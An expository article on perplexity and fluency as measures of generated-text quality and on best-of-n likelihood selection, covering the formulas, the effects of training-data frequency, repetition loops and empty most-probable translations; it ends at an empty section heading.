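# Perplexity and fluency as proxies for the quality and safety of generated text, and in best-of-n selection

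## What perplexity and fluency measure, and how best-of-n selection works

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that might come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Perplexity is the usual way of reporting that probability, and a lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. Fluency, by contrast, is how natural and well formed a text seems to a reader, though many papers take low perplexity as a sign of it.

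The model already computes these probabilities as it writes. If they also distinguish good output from bad, a developer could have a model write many answers and keep the most probable one, without paying people or running a second model to grade them. Published results are mixed. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system that revisits its own answers to scientific questions, found that correct answers clustered at low perplexity and wrong ones at higher values. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, drew 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a set of competition mathematics problems. Perplexity did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, and it favoured responses that contained no answer.

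### From the next token to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, which here gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position, until it picks a special token that marks the end.

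The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, one factor per token. Products of hundreds of fractions become unmanageably small, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Write x for the prompt and y₁ to yₘ for the m tokens of the answer:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This sum is the log-probability of the text. It is never above zero, and each further token lowers it or, at best, leaves it where it was. Dividing by m gives the average log-probability per token, and perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average:

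perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × log p(y | x) )

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/6, its perplexity is 6, which matches the uncertainty of guessing the roll of a fair die. Kang and colleagues point out that picking the answer with the lowest perplexity is the same as picking the one with the highest average log-probability, because perplexity falls as average log-probability rises.

Ranking answers by total log-probability can select a different answer than ranking them by perplexity. Suppose a model writes two answers to one question. Answer A has 4 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and answer B has 16 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8.

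| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 4 | 16 |
| Probability of each token | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total probability | 0.0625 | about 0.028 |
| Total log-probability | −2.77 | −3.57 |
| Average log-probability | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 1.25 |

A has the higher total probability, but B has the lower perplexity. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Total probability measures how often the model would produce exactly that answer, and it would produce A more than twice as often as B. Perplexity measures how predictable the answer was per token, and B was more predictable at every step. Regardless of content, total probability favours short answers and perplexity favours predictable padding. Adding four stock closing words, each with a probability of 0.99, would lower A's perplexity from 2 to about 1.42.

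Researchers treat total and average negative log-likelihood as separate scores. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) lists both among its selection methods, although their accuracies on its smaller test model always differed by less than one percentage point. A choice that can matter a great deal in theory can therefore make very little difference on a particular set of questions.

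### Three uses of the word

The oldest use of perplexity grades a model and leaves the text alone. Take a fixed collection of human writing that the model did not train on, and compute the perplexity of that writing under the model. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out why this works. The logarithm of the perplexity, multiplied by the length of the texts, splits into two parts:

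H(human text) + D(human text ‖ model)

H is the entropy of the human text, roughly how unpredictable the text itself is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they match. The comparison uses the same human text for every model, so H is the same for all of them, and a model with lower perplexity must have probabilities closer to the true ones.

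A model with lower perplexity does not necessarily give more right answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that perplexity depends on both how often a model is right and how confident it is. Their simplest case is a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 has a perplexity of about 1.9, while one that is right 80% of the time with a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.5. The more accurate model scores worse because perplexity penalizes confident errors heavily.

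They also show that averaging over tokens can hide an error. For a wide class of models built on the Transformer, the standard design, they prove that if a model copies some long string of bits with near-total confidence, it copies another string wrongly at almost the same perplexity. In their experiments, the first string was a run of zeros and the second was the same run with a 1 at the end. One failure among very many tokens barely changes the average. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary answers. If every token in a 300-token text has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lowering one token's probability to 0.01 raises it only to about 1.27, yet that token may be the date or dosage on which the whole answer depends.

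The other two uses of perplexity grade a text, and people rely on them when they take probability as a sign of quality. In one, the model that wrote the text also scores it. Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, call this self-perplexity. They had a small instruction-trained LLaMA-3 model edit human texts and write new ones from a short brief, then used the same model to score all the texts. Across film reviews, news articles, encyclopaedia entries and scientific abstracts, the human originals had a perplexity of 17.67, the model's edits of them 7.99, and its own compositions 4.17. For film reviews alone, human writing scored 28.02 and the model's own 2.93. These scores make more sense as a measure of familiarity than of quality, because text from a model's own distribution is predictable under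 that distribution. If they measured quality, the model's reviews would be far better than the human ones.

The third use scores text with a separate model. It is common in research on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability that such a model gives to its own output is impractical to compute, so researchers collect samples and measure their perplexity under a fixed outside model, typically GPT-2 Large, from 2019. They call the result generative perplexity. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) and *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) both define it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under the outside model.

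The formula looks like the one for human text, but the generator and the human text have changed places. Franca and Tong give the new split:

H(generator) + D(generator ‖ scoring model)

The first part is no longer a constant, because it depends on the system under test. A generator can therefore improve its score by writing less varied text as well as by writing more like the scoring model. It gets the best possible score by always producing the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

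Franca and Tong then built generators with no model of grammar. One outputs the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, over and over. Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real text from the corpus. On a second corpus, of short news sentences, a similar generator that repeats 64 tokens scored better than human text, with a perplexity of 29.4 against 56.9.

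People who use perplexity know that heavy repetition can make it misleadingly low. *RangeSWA* (2026) warns of this and reports generative perplexity alongside two checks, one on the variety of vocabulary and one on repeated four-word sequences. The vocabulary check doesn't catch the 400-token recital, though, because its words are more varied than those of the human text.

### Fluency, and what it leaves out

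Fluency is a reader's judgement. People can rate it, or a model can rate it in their place, but no formula defines it. The case for using perplexity as a substitute rests on correlation. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* states that predictability under the reference model "empirically correlates with higher perceived fluency". That is plausible over the range of text that ordinary models produce, where a garbled sentence usually contains several improbable tokens, but the recited word lists fall outside that range.

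Researchers still report perplexity even when they doubt its value. Chang and colleagues write that perplexity does not directly correspond to fluency as people perceive it, but they use it as their measure of text quality. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) report perplexity "only because it is customary" in their field, watermarking, which hides an identifying pattern in a model's choice of words. Their method divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step and strongly raises the scores of one half, so that the sequence of halves forms a code. This pushes the model away from its most probable tokens, which raises perplexity. For 200-token texts by Llama 2 7B, scored with the much newer Gemma 4 31B, median perplexity was 4.22 without the watermark and 9.58 with it.

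In a separate test, a version of Gemma 4 31B judged which of two product reviews or social media posts seemed more like genuine human writing. At the shorter of two lengths, it chose the watermarked text 49.0% of the time and the unwatermarked text 39.7%, and the rest were ties. This test used a different generator and different prompts from the perplexity measurement, so it doesn't show that the judge preferred the texts whose perplexity had doubled. The paired texts also differed in how the generator picked tokens, as well as in the watermark. Still, someone looking only at perplexity would have expected serious damage, but the judge mostly described the paired texts as about equally good.

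The same paper includes a sample that shows fluent text can be factually wrong. Llama 2 7B continued an encyclopaedia-style passage about the blues singer Lead Belly with smooth, confident music history in which he wrote a song in the 1860s, about two decades before he was born.

So fluency needs to stay apart from several other qualities that people may have in mind when they call an answer good:

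- **Accuracy** is agreement with the facts, or, in a test with an answer key, with the key.
- **Truthfulness** is narrower: not repeating falsehoods that many people believe. A model can do well on a chemistry exam and still tell a user that humans use only a tenth of their brains.
- **Helpfulness** is whether the answer does what the person needed. "I don't know" is truthful and seldom much help.
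- **Safety** is whether the answer avoids causing or assisting harm.

These qualities can conflict. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate safety training with a request for advice on embezzling money. One possible reply declines because embezzlement is a felony, and the other begins with fake expense reports. The second reply is fluent, quite possibly accurate, and helpful to the person who asked, but training should teach the model to prefer the first. The formula for perplexity doesn't include any of these qualities. If probability correlates with them, it does so because of what the model learned, and the correlation needs separate evidence for each quality.

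### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection turns a score into a way of producing better answers. It goes like this:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it write an answer, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability.
2. Do this n times from the same prompt, independently, so that no attempt sees the others.
3. Compute a score for each of the n answers.
4. Return the answer with the highest score and throw the rest away.

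Best-of-n selection is called likelihood selection when the score is the total or average log-probability. Kang and colleagues ran best-of-n selection on the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers from a single batch of 64, so that they applied every scoring method they compared to the same candidates.

The first step must be random because greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, would produce n copies of the same answer. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text overall, called the mode. Suppose the first token is X with a probability of 0.6 or Y with 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding chooses X, so its text has a probability of at most 0.18, while the best text starting with Y has a probability of 0.36.

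A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 10, the example's four words are almost equally likely. They note that greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while plain sampling picks odd tokens often enough to spoil a sentence, because each one is rare but there are so many of them. Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. In best-of-n, the candidates are nearly identical if the temperature is too low, and most of them are bad if it is too high.

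The kind of model that writes and scores the candidates also matters. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text and yields a base model. The second trains it to follow instructions, and the third trains it to produce the responses that people, or another model, preferred. The fourth rewards it for reaching correct answers on problems a program can check. The result is an aligned model. A base model's probabilities estimate what would come next in its training text. Later training changes those probabilities, so the same answer can have a low perplexity under one model and a high perplexity under the other.

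Likelihood selection has been a commercial feature. OpenAI's *Create completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes a best_of option that generates up to 20 completions and returns the one with the highest log-probability per token. The option is being phased out. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three models that the reference page lists. In research, the method is now used mainly as a baseline. *ModeX* (2026), for example, compares lowest-perplexity selection with other methods on news summaries, computer code and mathematics.

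Perplexity is attractive for selection because it adds almost no computation when the model that writes the answers also supplies the score, whereas a separate scoring model has to read every candidate. Either way, the writing model has to generate n answers to get one. The main alternative is a reward model, which people train to predict which answers readers will prefer. Kang and colleagues note that a reward model often needs about as many parameters as the model whose answers it grades. Majority voting takes less computation, but it returns the final answer that most of the samples reach, so it works only where a program can tell whether two answers agree.

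None of these methods can return a correct answer if none of the n samples is correct. Coverage, the share of prompts with at least one correct sample, cannot fall as n grows. The returned answers improve with coverage only if the score can pick out the correct sample from a growing number of wrong ones.

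## How training data decides which text is probable

During pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts a model to make the token that actually comes next in its corpus, the collection of text it trains on, more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the corpus. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, followed 900 times by "Paris" and 100 times by "Lyon". If nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two cases, the model gets its best training score by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, even if the right answer is Lyon.

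A model also has to generalize from similar text, because most passages longer than a sentence or so do not appear in its training data. New text is probable when its wording, grammatical pattern or stated facts resemble those of text that is frequent in that data.

### Frequent phrases, familiar templates and common words

The simplest way for text to become probable is to occur often in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models of every size it tested had memorized some heavily duplicated texts, such as open-source software licences.

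Frequency also affects tasks where it should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that a model trained to guess the next word would do better on probable answers even when a fixed rule determines the answer. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the same rule applies to every message. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason, improved on its predecessors in many tests but was still more accurate on probable outputs. Both systems are now old, and the gap may be smaller in current ones.

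A new sentence can also be probable if it fills a familiar pattern with different words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) reduced text to its parts of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template. They studied the open model OLMo-7B and found 75% of its templates in Dolma, its public pretraining corpus. The model learned them early. After 4 billion tokens of training, six-token passages that fitted a template had an average perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other passages of that length. More random sampling didn't remove the templates. At every setting tried, about 96% to 98% of the model's film-review summaries contained at least one.

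Templates make it easy to produce false text that looks right. A scholarly reference, for instance, always has an author, a year, a title and a publisher or journal. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book with different publication years.

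Common words make a text more probable. Suppose that at one point in a 20-token sentence a model gives "big" a probability of 0.1 and "capacious" 0.0001. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, choosing "capacious" lowers the sentence's total log-probability by 6.9 and raises its perplexity by about 41%, even though the meaning hardly changes. Simple sentences should also be more probable, because an unusual construction contains more points at which the next word is hard to guess. But repetition in the training data can override this tendency. The prose of a software licence is complex but very predictable, because the corpus contains so many copies.

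### One meaning, many wordings

Two answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently get separate probabilities. If people can phrase a correct answer in many ways, each wording may therefore be less probable than a wrong answer that almost always takes the same form. Here is an invented example for the question "Can lightning hit the same place twice?"

| Answer | Correct? | Probability |
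| --- | --- | --- |
| "Lightning never strikes twice." | No | 0.25 |
| "Yes, it can." | Yes | 0.18 |
| "Yes, and it often does." | Yes | 0.15 |
| "It can hit the same place many times." | Yes | 0.12 |
| "Yes, it hits tall buildings every year." | Yes | 0.09 |
| "Nothing stops it from doing so." | Yes | 0.06 |
| All other answers together | Mixed | 0.15 |

The five correct wordings have a total probability of 0.60, so a random draw is right at least 60% of the time. But the false proverb is the most probable string, at 0.25. With ten draws, the chance that the proverb appears at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and selection by total log-probability then returns it. Averaging over tokens would change the effect of length but still score each wording separately.

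Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) and studied it in multiple-choice tests, where a program usually picks the option with the highest probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, so a wrong option such as "puddle" can get a higher probability than the right one. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "Canada" a higher one than "U.S. of A."

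Their remedy is to divide out how common each wording is to begin with:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | generic lead-in)

The generic lead-in is a short phrase such as "the answer is:", without the question. An odd wording has a low probability after both the question and the lead-in, so dividing one probability by the other largely cancels the effect of its oddness. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on the commonsense test that includes the bath question. But on the easier half of another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The correction helps in most cases, but it evidently also removes some useful information from the raw probability.

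*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change which option ranks first if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and the unlisted strings total 0.25, adding all of that 0.25 to the second option raises it only to 0.45.

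Any one wording of a long answer usually has a low probability, because there are many ways to say the same thing. If each sentence of a ten-sentence explanation has five equally good wordings, the explanation has almost ten million versions, and each gets a tiny share of the probability. A stock reply has only a few versions, so each can get a larger share. Holtzman and colleagues note that generic answers such as "I don't know" often get a high probability.

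### Tracing predictable passages to the corpus

If text that is frequent in the training data is probable, then highly probable passages might be copies of that data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training corpus, The Pile, is public. They chose four topics with distinctive vocabularies and took 40 Wikipedia articles on each. They cut a passage of 20 to 40 tokens from each article as a prompt, and the model continued each prompt five times, for 800 continuations in total.

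The researchers looked in these for runs of at least six tokens in which every token had a probability of 0.9 or more. The runs averaged 12 to 14 tokens. They slid a six-token window along each run, one token at a time, so a run of nine tokens gave four windows, and searched the corpus for an exact copy of each window.

| Topic | Windows | At least one exact match | 50 or more matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
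| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 50% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 14% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 17% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 8% |
| All topics | 4,701 | 41% | about 21% |

The search found no exact copy in The Pile for most of the highly predictable windows. One unmatched window, "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", is ordinary language in cryptography. The high figure for drugs probably reflects the large amount of biomedical literature in The Pile, where long drug names recur.

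Lowering the temperature produced more predictable text, but that text was no more likely to be copied. On the genetics prompts, the model produced 8,787 predictable windows at a temperature of 0.2 and 1,337 at 0.7, with more repetition loops at 0.2. Of these windows, 33% had an exact match at 0.2 and 36% at 0.7.

A match doesn't prove copying, either. A window with 50 or more matches is usually a stock expression that many people write independently. About a fifth of the windows repeated part of the prompt, which inflates the number of matches because the prompts came from the corpus. The best candidates for copying are the windows with 1 to 49 matches, roughly 20% of the total. They are few enough for a person to check against the sources, which also makes them useful in looking for leaks of private text. The threshold of 0.9 is a little looser than it sounds, because Wuhrmann and colleagues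 computed the probabilities at a temperature of 0.7. When only two tokens are possible, a probability of about 0.82 at temperature 1 becomes 0.9 at temperature 0.7.

The 59% of windows without a match aren't necessarily original, because exact matching misses some of what the model took from its training data. The search index splits text into tokens differently from Pythia, so it can miss a passage that is in the corpus. It can't detect near copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a model may memorize a version that differs from the original only in a comma or a semicolon, or several such versions. When Shaib and colleagues compared parts of speech instead of words, they found 0.8% to 3.1% more memorized texts than with verbatim matching, often with a changed number or a synonym. A string search also can't find a fact that the model learned from one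 sentence and stated in another.

Other work on memorization also finds that perplexity is an uncertain sign of copying. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that low-perplexity sequences are far more likely to be memorized than high-perplexity ones, but that perplexity did not predict which of the passages with many duplicates in the corpus the model had memorized. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, the largest model reproduced some passages that were rare in the corpus, which tended to be easy to complete. It also failed to exactly reproduce some passages that occurred thousands of times, though many of its versions differed only in unimportant characters.

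### Frequent facts and accurate answers

The link between training data and accuracy is easier to measure for facts than for phrases. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

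Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. On a second set of questions, people who were given the background text did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few. This is good evidence that the documents make the model more accurate, even though the document count is crude, because in a manual check only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

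In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked OLMo-7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages over the course of its training. By the end, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. In English, predicting that the model knows a fact if at least 108 documents mention its subject and object together was right 82% of the time. In Spanish, even the best threshold was right only 60% of the time, because the model also knew many facts that were rare in Spanish. The researchers attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common.

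A language model can easily learn some facts from few examples in a single language. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that OLMo-7B matched stars to their constellations with 84% accuracy, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus.

A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In the models with open training corpora, including OLMo 2, accuracy rose both with how often the particular name appeared in the corpus and with how often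 the person or thing appeared under any name. A model can thus have learned a fact and still give it a low probability when the question is phrased in an unfamiliar way.

Larger models recall more rare facts. In 16 of the models that Smith and colleagues tested, size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of references. Their fitted formula implies that making a model ten times larger helped about as much as multiplying the number of publications on a topic by 1,600. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers used publication counts as a stand-in for frequency in the training data, which they couldn't inspect. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used papers' citation counts as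 a similar stand-in and compared them with how often the papers' titles occur in a searchable corpus. Models invented authors less often for highly cited papers.

These are all tests of recall. Frequency seems to matter less when a model can take the answer from a document it has been given. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell on questions about the documents. If the model had been relying on recall, accuracy should have fallen most for documents whose original names were frequent. The correlation was −0.10, and its confidence interval included zero.

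### When frequency and truth coincide

How often a claim appears in the training data is a good guide to its truth when people write about the fact often and mostly get it right, but a poor guide for rare facts and for errors that many people repeat in the same form.

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences from model answers by hand and counted how often the subject and object of each sentence occur near each other in Wikipedia. Only 24% of the sentences were correct when the pair never occurred together, compared with 81% when it did so at least 20 times. The counts also helped in training. A small Llama model scored 66.2% on one trivia test when the training rewarded frequent pairings as well as correct answers, compared with 59.6% without the reward for frequent pairings. But the counts often mislead, since about a quarter of the sentences with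 no support were true and about a fifth of those with the most support were false.

Rare facts are a problem because most things appear rarely in training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's corpus and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the great majority appear far less. It hypothesizes that a model asked which of two countries is larger may name the one that appears more often in its training data, whether or not it is larger.

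Repeated errors are harder to study in a real corpus, where true and false statements differ in more than their truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, therefore trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the correct solution had the lower perplexity in 87% of pairs for a model with 86 million parameters. Much of that advantage arose because each problem had one correct solution, while the model divided the rest of its probability among many possible mistakes. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all those mistakes, the correct solution had 59% of the total, compared with the 50% it would get from a model that merely reproduced the proportions in the corpus.

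The result was different when the errors followed one consistent false rule. The correct solution then had between 44% and 49% of the probability at every model size, and the small shortfall from 50% was largely an effect of length. Training had given the models no preference for the truth. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct solution had 56% of the probability in that case, which Krestnikov cannot explain. These are tiny models trained on artificial data, but the main contrast makes sense, because scattered errors divide their probability among many wrong answers while a consistent error puts it all on one.

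The web contains many errors of the second kind, including the misconceptions in the TruthfulQA test. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched public corpora for 12 disputed or debunked medical associations, such as the one between vaccines and autism. They found that a non-negligible portion of the documents supported such claims, and that models could repeat them.

More training doesn't reliably fix this. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed OLMo 3 obviously true and obviously false statements with the correct labels, then asked it to label less obvious ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true but sounds false. During pretraining, the model switched back and forth between labelling such statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. It kept switching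 even after trillions of tokens, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable.

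## Why the most probable text is often poor

Garbled text is usually improbable, so choosing more probable text improves quality up to a point. But the most probable texts under a model are often repetitive, dull or even empty.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages with a wide range of log-probabilities under OpenAI's GPT-2. The five-point rating scale ran from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, which Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. They give three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu as examples. The perplexities below assume 30 tokens per continuation, the length in their main experiment.

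| Log-probability | Perplexity | Continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −229 | about 2,100 | Strings of letters and fragments of names |
| −86 | about 18 | A reasonable sentence about leaving a message or calling |
| −23 | about 2.2 | A few new words, then the prompt again, word for word |

Each point on the curve averages only five passages, so the turning point is approximate. It would also differ for another model or passage length. A total log probability of −58 over 30 tokens is a perplexity of about 7.

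Fewer than 0.5% of random samples from GPT-2 were past the turning point. A single random sample will therefore rarely be past it, but a program that searches for the most probable text is likely to end up there, and best-of-n selection may too when n is large.

Probability isn't a good target even below the turning point. Zhang and colleagues built a method that draws whole passages at random, discards any above the turning point and favours the more probable of the rest. It performed worse than ordinary methods, which choose one token at a time.

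In the 2021 version of their paper, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues suggest that training is partly why the most probable text is often poor. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving human text a low probability, but only slightly for giving some probability to bad text. Good text therefore becomes probable, but some bad text can be just as probable.

### How repetition builds up

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of generating text from GPT-2 Large. One was beam search, which looks for probable text more thoroughly than greedy decoding by extending several partial texts by one token at each step and keeping the most probable results. Another was nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.95.

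The model continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages for each method. The researchers counted a passage as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Passages ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, keeping 16 texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
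| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far too predictable, while plain sampling produced text that was less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. Beam search has fewer loops than greedy decoding in the table, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduce looping largely because they produce shorter texts. Given a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over with a beam width of 32, and stopped immediately after the prompt with a width of 64 or more.

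Loops form because each repeat makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, including phrases made by random sampling. Here is an invented example in which a model repeats a ten-token sentence:

| Occurrence | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
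| Second | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fifth | 0.99 | 0.90 |

By the fifth occurrence of the sentence, random sampling has only a 10% chance of leaving the loop before the sentence ends. Greedy decoding cannot leave it, because the repeated token is the most probable one at every position. Perplexity also improves as the text gets worse, from 2.5 for the first sentence alone to about 1.4 for all five together.

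Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the standard training objective, which they say makes models assign too much probability to repeats and frequent words. Penalizing such tokens during training made the output less repetitive without worsening perplexity on human text. In human evaluations, beam search from the retrained model beat nucleus sampling. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) puts more weight on the training data, having found a strong correlation across five datasets between the amount of repetition in the training text and in the generated text. Both explanations could be right, since a small tendency learned from the data is enough to start a loop.

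### When the most probable translation is empty

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the most probable translations. For machine translation, this ruled out the possibility that greedy decoding and beam search, which are approximate search methods, were missing a text that is both more probable and better.

Their search starts with a complete translation found by beam search. It then explores other translations token by token, and abandons any partial one whose log-probability is already below that of the best complete translation so far. Adding a token always lowers a text's total log-probability, so no continuation of an abandoned translation could be more probable than the best one. The search is slow, but it is guaranteed to find the most probable translation.

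An exact search, which always finds the model's most probable output, was run on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, was 2.1 for the exact search and 30.3 for beam search keeping 10 candidates. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were usable because of those misses. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, also shows BLEU peaking at a beam of 10 and then falling as the translations become too short.

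A stronger model reduced the problem, but even with the best system that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, the most probable output was empty for 25.8% of the sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences. With their main model, the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which a Chinese–English translation model's most probable output for a headline about a bombing in Thailand is an empty text. The empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, compared with −9.60 for "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people". The model would therefore produce the empty translation about once in 2,700 random samples, and that particular good translation about once in 15,000. Nearly all the remaining probability is spread over other wordings, each less probable than the empty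 text.

Dividing by length, as perplexity does, removes most of the advantage of short texts. Stahlberg and Byrne found that, on about half of their test sentences, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without this correction and 36.4 with it, while beam search scored 37.0. When they restricted exact search to translations as long as the human one, it scored 37.9, higher than beam search. Length is therefore the main reason the most probable translations are poor, but it is not the main cause of the loops in GPT-2's stories and articles.

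### Typical text and the biased coin

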